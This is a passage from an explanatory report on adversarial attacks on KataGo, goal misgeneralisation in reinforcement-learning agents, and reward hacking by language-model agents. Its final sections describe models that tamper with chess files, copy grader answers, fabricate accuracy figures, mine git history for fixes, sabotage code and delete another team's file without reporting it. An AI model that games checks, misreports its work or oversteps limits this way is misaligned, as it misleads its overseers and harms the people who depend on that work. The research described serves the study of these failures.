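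In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, also beat KataGo, but by ordinary means. He lost the first game of the match and won the next two. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin planned to avoid fights and hold on to territory, and won the deciding game by 11.5 points.

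Shin was playing good Go that would presumably beat amateurs too, so his strategy doesn't qualify as an adversarial policy. Although he was the best player in the world, he needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, whereas Pelrine could give an older version nine stones and still win by using the cyclic attack.

### Why self-play can leave weaknesses

KataGo's reward was correct, since it depended on winning and the designers wanted a program that wins. Its failure is therefore one of generalisation, from the opponents it met in training to others. The designers would like a policy that does well against every opponent, which means solving

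$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} u(\pi, \pi')$$

where $u(\pi, \pi')$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$. This has the same form as adversarial training of classifiers, with an opponent in place of the altered pixels. But self-play doesn't search for the worst opponent $\pi'$. It uses a copy of $\pi$, which has the same blind spots. If the network thinks that a surrounded ring is safe, the copy on the other side sees no point in attacking it, and the mistake goes unpunished.

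A policy's exploitability is the difference between the best result any opponent can get against it and the result that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, but any adversary's results against the policy give a lower limit. Two perfect players who take each colour equally often would each win half the games, so an adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

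Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock. Playing against a copy of itself, it learns to always play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, so the agent seems to improve, but some opponent can beat each version in every game. The only unexploitable policy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability.

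Learning in small steps doesn't solve this. Take a simpler game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which their probabilities of heads exceed one half. If each player keeps adjusting in the direction that improves its own result, then

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hy, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y - hx$$

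where $h$ is a small step size. The best policies are at $x = y = 0$, but each step multiplies the squared distance from that point, $x^2 + y^2$, by $1 + h^2$. The players circle the solution and slowly drift away from it. The same arithmetic gave extra energy to the simulated weight on a spring.

The average of all the versions is much better than the latest one. If the versions cycle through rock, paper and scissors, their average plays each equally often, which is the optimal policy. Some idealised forms of self-play, in which each player learns to beat the average of its opponent's past play, provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit such a policy. Practising against old versions roughly approximates this process. But the runner that fell over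 had practised this way, so variety among its own past versions was not enough to protect it.

Some researchers have argued that real games are less like rock-paper-scissors than this suggests, because players in a game like Go become easier to rank as they improve. That may be true when strong players face each other, but the cyclic adversary is a weak player, and a program that is safe only against strong players can still be exploited.

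### Leagues, anchors and language models

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent that DeepMind presented in 2019, learned in a league that included opponents trained to find its weaknesses. The league's main agents tried to beat everyone. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of all these agents, and the main agents had to keep playing against them.

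The main agents met difficult opponents more often. If $w$ is an agent's chance of beating a particular opponent, the league could choose that opponent with a probability proportional to

$$(1 - w)^p$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock would soon meet an exploiter that plays paper. If it switched to scissors, another exploiter would learn rock, while the paper player stayed in the league. The agent could then do well only by mixing its choices.

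A league is in effect adversarial training with many attackers, and it removes only the weaknesses that its exploiters find. Wang and colleagues think that such methods may be more robust than self-play, but note that they need more computation. In Go, attacks took much more computation than defences, which suggests that the increase could be large.

Another approach is to stop the circling directly. DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego, trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which was updated from time to time. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) studies a version that uses the running average of the agent's past policies as the reference. In the game of heads and tails, suppose this average is already at the solution and every step also moves each player 2% of the way towards it. With $h = 0.1$, each step then multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $0.98^2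 \times 1.01$, or about 0.97, so the players spiral inwards. Savcı found an advantage only in games where ordinary self-play goes in circles. If KataGo's trouble is mainly that it never meets certain positions, such a penalty may not help.

A result from July 2026 looks more favourable to self-play. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write inputs that make other models misbehave, while training those models to resist. Defenders that trained against this improving attacker became more robust to attacks held back from training than defenders that faced attackers which didn't learn. Variety mattered here too, because an attacker that faced a single defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks, while a mixed group led it to look for each defender's particular weakness.

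This is consistent with the results in Go. The attacker and defenders were separate models with opposite rewards, so the method is closer to AlphaStar's league than to a program that plays copies of itself. The tests also differed, because Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries to beat the finished defender, while Wallace and colleagues mostly used held-back attacks and an attacker they had already trained. KataGo's defences also did well against existing attackers and failed only against newly trained ones.

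## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. KataGo also had a correct reward, but it lost to the cyclic attack because it misjudged an unfamiliar kind of position, not because it pursued the wrong goal.

Unlike a reward hack, pursuing the wrong goal scores badly on the training reward. An incompetent agent also scores badly, but its skills fail too, so it gets stuck or acts more or less at random.

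### CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, agents earn 10 points for reaching the coin and can earn points no other way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going right therefore earned the same reward in training as trying to get the coin. When the coin was moved, the agents usually ran past it. Their skills carried over because the training levels varied greatly in layout, but the coin's position never varied, so training did not teach them to seek the coin rather than go right.

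An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the real coin more often than that, so it may have attracted them a little. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that its own standard agent's small advantage may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

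Failures became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only 2% of the training levels, and rarer still when they moved it more often. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the last 20% of every level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in a level.

### Mazes, keys and a misleading guide

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and afterward the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In a second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a random place, so it could not rely on location. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

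In their third task, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying.

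Researchers designed those tests to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues describe one that arose in an agent built for another purpose. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it isn't told, and it loses points for a wrong visit. In training, a guide often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then substituted a guide that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, kept losing points, and scored far worse than random play. Its observations included the reward it had just received, so it could have detected the mistake. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost far fewer points through incompetence than it had by skilfully following the wrong guide.

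### Why the training levels can't settle the goal

Suppose the designers of CoinRun had wanted an agent that runs to the end of the level, rather than one that gets the coin, and had given it 10 points for touching the spot where the coin lies during training. In every training level, the same moves would have led to the same images and rewards. Training uses only the moves, images and rewards, so with the same random numbers it would have produced the same network. Once the coin is moved away from the end of the level, that network can't be right for both goals.

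Shah and colleagues give an example of an assistant that learns to book flights by looking for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain a customer's past choices. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. The first three rows of the table come from their example, and the last two are invented.

| Flight | Customer's score | Assistant's score |
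|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights rank the flight that the customer picked first. She never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so her choices don't show what she thinks of cost or night travel on their own. When the assistant is offered the two new flights, it books the one she would hate.

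### What decides instead

If the reward doesn't favour one goal over another, something else about the training must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that are simpler or that give feedback more often. Collecting keys, for example, gives feedback in small steps on the way to a chest. For CoinRun this is an explanation after the fact, since they had no separate measure of how simple each goal was. The corner maze gives better evidence. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region at the top right, heading for the corner was no longer a perfect substitute for finding the cheese, and it became a worse one as the region grew. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though seeking the cheese would have earned more reward.

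A likely reason the agent chose the yellow gem is its salience, meaning how easily the agent could detect it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the agent's picture made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

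Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this apparent switch from colour to shape to how a computer stores colour. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on green will then also go to a green line. On a plain black background, where textures couldn't interfere, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between those two lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line, so other causes may also contribute.

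These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of levels, so the seed alone could change the goal an agent learned. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who had trained and tested only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it.

The design of the network may also matter. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts the reward still to come. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor with the critic's goal would have stopped there, but the actor ran on through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The researchers attribute this difference between actor and critic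 to different built-in biases, but the two parts also have different functions, which could explain it just as well.

The evidence on the order of learning is indirect. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a small world with up to ten trees, where it earned a point for each tree it chopped down. New trees grow faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An untrained agent is too unskilled to chop too many trees, so at first every improvement in chopping earned it more reward. The agent eventually cut down everything and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. It pursued the goal it could learn first, but dropped that goal once the rewards contradicted it. The experiment doesn't show that an early goal would survive if nothing ever contradicted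 it. In a version where trees never grew back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and could no longer learn a better strategy.

### Looking for the levels where the agent does worst

The obvious remedy is to train on levels where the goals come apart, but designers may not know which levels those are. Regret offers a way to search for them. An agent's regret on a level is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return the agent gets:

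$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

where $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. Consider a mouse that always goes to the corner.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that only minimizes the mouse's score could choose the third maze, where the mouse learns nothing, but one that maximizes regret has to choose the second. Minimax regret means training the agent to make its highest regret on any level as low as possible.

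Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare minimizing the worst-case regret with the usual aim of a high average return. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then averages only 0.01 below the best possible return, and training may stop there because it never reaches the exact optimum. On its worst level, the same mouse has a regret of 1, the maximum.

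An agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is provably also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the levels. The proof is short if the agent can see which level it is in. One policy could then be optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on each level. However, the theorem assumes that training gets the agent that close to the minimum.

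### PAIRED and its collusion

In practice nobody knows the best possible return on a new level. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, got round this with a method called PAIRED, which trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designers want. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels. The adversary designs the levels. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average:

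$$\text{regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big]$$

where $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are the two agents' attempts at the level and $U$ is the return. If the antagonist scores 0, 0.6 and 0.9 and the protagonist 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.8. The adversary and the antagonist earn this number as a reward, and the protagonist loses it.

The adversary earns nothing from an impossible level, because both agents fail. If quick solutions score higher, it earns the most from the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve, so the levels get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed. The protagonists solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them score low solved 10% and 0%, and agents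 trained on random levels solved neither. These tests measured how well the agents solved new mazes, not whether they had learned the right goal.

The regret estimate is itself a proxy reward, and in a robotics experiment the adversary exploited it. Dharna and colleagues report that the adversary could change the resistance of a simulated robot's joints while the robot was moving. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, which the adversary was rewarded for, but the protagonist learned nothing useful.

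The team never fully established how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the adversary could tell from the robot's position which one was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise. This couldn't happen in the mazes, because the adversary finished each level before either agent entered it. But letting the adversary act during the trial doesn't always lead to collusion. In the published experiments, the adversary also pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every step, and PAIRED worked.

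### Later methods without an antagonist

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two newer methods that have no antagonist to favour. The first, a form of prioritised level replay, draws random levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. The second, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels it keeps. Both estimate regret as the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return there.

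With ordinary domain randomisation, which draws levels at random throughout training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The keys-and-chests task also needed about 10%, but a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish needed only 1%, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not apply to every task. In the corner maze, both regret-based methods worked at 1%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best return for each level, it worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

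Choosing training levels by regret can fail when the estimate of regret is wrong. In the keys and chests task, ACCEL with the ordinary estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The levels that mattered had few chests, so the agent rarely did well on them by luck. Its best result so far was therefore well below what was possible, which made the estimated regret too small.

Both methods also depend on what the designers supply. Replay can't train the agent on a moved cheese if no level has one, although ACCEL can create such a level if its edits are allowed to move the cheese. The reward must be correct on those rare levels too. If it isn't, a method that prioritizes them will train the agent more on the incorrect reward.

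In two-player games, difficulty depends on both the level and the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a method that keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent, because pairing the hardest level on average with the hardest opponent on average may not give the hardest combination.

Where no suitable levels exist, Shah and colleagues suggest training several models and consulting a person whenever the models disagree. But most of the agents in the coloured-line experiment preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so a small group of them would probably have agreed, and no person would have been consulted.

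### Hard cases for the definition

The yellow gem and the red line are also a problem for the definition of goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct for the yellow lines used in training, but the designers never specified what a red line or a yellow gem was worth. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human judgments, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But they note that OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If those people would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the reward was wrong and the model did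 what it was trained to do.

It can also be unclear whether an agent has kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues say an agent has the wrong goal if it acts in a goal-directed way but earns a low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that it be capable of the intended task, meaning it could do the task well after a little extra training. An agent that can't see a line on its shrunken screen may still head skilfully for a gem. It has the wrong goal by the first definition, but by the second it may only lack a skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a wrong goal and a missing skill are hard to separate in agents that set their own targets, because such an agent has to know whether it can reach a target to judge whether the target is worth choosing.

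*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition by Langosco and colleagues also leaves open how low the reward must be. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which it collected apples for points and shields against monsters. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on long games. It is a matter of degree whether the agent has the wrong goal or pursues the right one slightly inefficiently.

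### A goal or only responses

An agent that never saw the coin moved during training may not have a goal at all. On a sceptical reading, it has only learned responses, such as pressing right and jumping when something is in the way, and people add the description "it wants to reach the end". Shah and colleagues can accept this, since their definition requires only that the behaviour fit a goal, not that the agent represent one internally.

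Langosco and colleagues tried to make the difference measurable. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first model averages over possible goals $R$, each with a prior weight $\eta(R)$, and the second averages over fixed rules $d$ for responding to what the agent observes. On a 20-by-20 grid, the estimated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old position and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

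This shows that the measure can separate the two failures, but it only weakly answers the sceptic. The paths came from hand-written programs, not trained networks. The rules the measure had to beat were very limited, because they could respond only to the kind of square directly ahead. The calculation also quickly becomes infeasible in larger worlds.

A better test is to change the situation so that a goal and a habit lead to different behaviour. The permeable wall in CoinRun did this. An agent that wanted to reach the end of the level should have stopped there or turned back, but this one kept running right, which favours the sceptic. Another test would be a level in which the only way to the end starts by going left. An agent that runs right out of habit should get stuck there, whereas one with the goal of reaching the end should find the detour.

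The maze agents' behavior is harder to explain as habit, because the route to a corner often leads away from it first. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of one agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a small region at the top right. About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels track where the cheese is. When they changed a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the location that the altered number represented. If the agent had learned only a collection of responses to particular views, this change should not have given it a new target while leaving its maze-solving skill intact.

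Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals that depend on the context, rather than a single, steady one. In mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese in 71.4% of cases, and it was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. Three distances were enough to predict its choice 82.4% of the time. A sceptic could call the switch between goals just a response to the context, though each route still takes planning or something like it. Altering the number didn't send the mouse to some parts of the maze, especially those far from its usual path to the corner.

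## Language models that exploit games and tests

Unlike the agents described so far, a language model can both act and answer questions about what it is doing. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it run commands on a computer and read the results. They then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing software that has to pass a set of tests. The reward for passing the tests is a proxy for the true objective, which is working software.

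As in Pong, training strengthens whatever reliably precedes a reward, including tricks that pass the tests without doing the work. Unlike with a Pong agent, anyone can ask a language model whether a trick is acceptable. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's setup. The models used these strategies even though they rejected them when asked. METR concludes that the cheating did not result from the models misunderstanding what users wanted.

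### Chess against an unbeatable opponent

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. The models could run commands on the computer that held the game. Some reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, changed the file that recorded the position. Older models without this training did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

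*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives figures from the study's revised version. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won by playing normally. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

The trick resembles ghost crafting in Minecraft, where the reward program also checked a record of the game instead of what had happened in it. But the models would have lost if they had played honestly, and the instruction to win did not rule out tampering. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how they would behave on tasks they could do honestly.

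### How training changes the rate

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, which include office work and programming. In one, the model records sales and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. In another, it sorts a user's emails and finds one in which a colleague suggests replacing the email assistant, which is the model itself. A single hidden email is weak evidence, so the researchers also showed models a similar suggestion about a Slack assistant and counted only the difference in how often they hid the two. In the programming settings, one test has an incorrect expected answer, so a program can pass every test only by reproducing the mistake. Grok 4 exploited the settings most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

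To see what reinforcement learning contributes, the researchers compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after this training. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier value, so a model that cheated 10% of the time would then cheat 13% to 27% of the time. The average rise was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training was programming.

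Part of the increase comes from greater skill. Before the training, some models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat at all, as with the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the leading models' training tasks, so they couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

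*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a larger difference between two models with the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, used an exploit in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero wasn't trained on the example answers, which may have taught V3 something about acceptable behaviour.

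The length of a model's reasoning seems to matter much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited the settings more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting. With no reasoning, the two Claude models cheated at least as often as they did at high effort.

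### Shortcuts when honest work is possible

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or building a program that makes predictions. Every task had an honest solution. A grader recalculated the results in a place the model couldn't access, and another program searched the record of each run for shortcuts.

In one task, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It came across the grader's answer file and copied the answers. In another, R1-Zero had to train a prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the code that would check its work, saw that the code never opened the program, and submitted an empty file in place of the program, along with invented accuracy figures.

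The benchmark also has harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and the same loopholes. An honest solution took a median of 23 commands in these versions, compared with 12 in the standard ones. The table shows how often some of the models used an exploit.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
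| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The rise for each of the two Claude models is too small to be reliable on its own, but a rise across all 13 is very unlikely to be due to chance. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, which usually presented the shortcut as sensible. One model reasoned that checking a folder of precomputed summaries would be more efficient than scanning the logs, and another that it should prioritise a valid submission because time was short. METR, by contrast, describes models that disowned the strategy they used. The benchmark's instructions didn't forbid opening the grader's files, so some of these cases look more like cutting corners than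 deliberate disobedience.

### Forbidding an exploit or removing it

An explicit ban removes that ambiguity. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, in which they had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Each model tried each exercise under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. Without the cheated passes, the success rate was 26.1%.

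The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. These runs are clearer evidence than the chess games that a model can break a rule it has been given, because the instructions stated the rule.

In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, instructions that named and forbade the exploit nearly ended the false sales but helped much less in programming. Letting the models skip a task they couldn't do also helped. When they could leave out the summary of the empty file, the rate at which they made one up fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. Evidently, some of the cheating had happened because the models had no honest way to finish the task.

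Designers can forbid only the exploits they think of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore tests whether a general warning also prevents exploits it doesn't mention, by varying how much the instructions reveal about a planted loophole.

Removing a shortcut works better than forbidding models to use it. When *Reward Hacking Benchmark* moved the grader's files out of reach, checked each step and protected the scoring code, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could mostly do the work without the shortcuts. But these safeguards, like patches to a physics engine, block only the exploits that the designers know about.

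### Answers left in the repository

One such gap went unnoticed in widely used programming tests. To make a task, developers often take a bug that someone has already fixed in a public project, restore the project to its state before the fix and ask the model to repair it. They then check the model's repair with the tests that came with the real fix. But projects use git, a program that keeps earlier and later versions of every file. If the developers restore the old files without deleting the later versions, the real fix is still on the disk.

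Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, cites reports that agents found existing fixes by reading later versions of the code in SWE-bench, for years the standard test of coding agents. The software company Cursor found that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful attempts. Blocking its access to the project's history and the internet lowered its score substantially.

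For the experiment, Gui removed the leak by keeping later versions of the projects off the disk and running the models without an internet connection. The study therefore counts attempts to find the answer, not successes. Nine models worked on 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per task. Nearly every model made some attempts, usually after honest work had stalled. They searched the project's history first, then git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the computer. One model remembered the project's published code and tried to download it. Another reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the files.

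The models made these attempts mainly on hard tasks. None did so when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, made no attempts, apart from looking up installed software in a task that called for it.

The study's results show only whether a model tried something at least once in three runs, so they don't give a rate of cheating. Its most severe category also includes listing the computer's system folders, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons. The study did not test any OpenAI models.

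The leak is the same kind of flaw as the gaps in the simulators and the faulty boundary that let the StarCraft agents run out of bounds. The reward was sensible, since a program that passes the tests is usually correct, but the environment contained something its designers thought they had removed.

A language model can try searching for a stored answer on any computer, whereas box surfing is useless where agents have to push against the ground, and the Q\*bert bug is useless in any other game. Gui believes the models learned to search from training tasks that leaked the answer, and then kept doing it where there was nothing to find. If so, a specification failure in training became a generalisation failure later, as with the mouse that went to the corner after the researchers had moved the cheese. The experiment can't confirm this, because Gui didn't see the training tasks. Models could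 also have picked up the habit from text written by programmers, who often search a project's history when they are stuck.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that cheating on tests can spread to other behavior, which makes it a more serious problem. They took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could exploit. In one trick, the program stopped early and reported success before the tests could find a mistake.

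The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of other misconduct, which the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of the cases where they asked about its goals, its reasoning described harmful goals and a plan to appear harmless.

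Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent. The training never included situations where a model that had learned to behave well only in conversation would act differently from one that had learned to behave well in general. Training in CoinRun had the same kind of gap.

A one-line change to the instructions used during reinforcement learning worked better. It told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated on more than 99% of them, but the later misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. They attribute its effect to the text a model first learns from, in which people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways too. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore strengthen a character that breaks rules in general,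 but cheating doesn't imply such a character when the instructions allow it.

The two versions of training rewarded the same behaviour, but the resulting models behaved differently in other situations. As in CoinRun, the reward alone did not determine what the models learned.

The spread was easier to produce than it would normally be because the researchers had told the model about the exploits in advance and chosen tasks where those exploits worked. Many of the tests of misconduct were staged situations, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* notes that the effect appeared only in some evaluations. Inoculation does not stop the cheating itself, so a developer who relied on it would still have a model that writes broken software that passes tests.

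*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also found that models trained on examples of cheating that did little harm went on to cheat more in tasks where doing so required serious harm and avoiding oversight. The paper calls this "some evidence" that rewarding one kind of cheating encourages others. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic again found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

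### Rates in December 2026

On 6 December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan had launched five days earlier.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did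 not report the deletion.

The table combines results from Gray Swan with those that InternetUA lists for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
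| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

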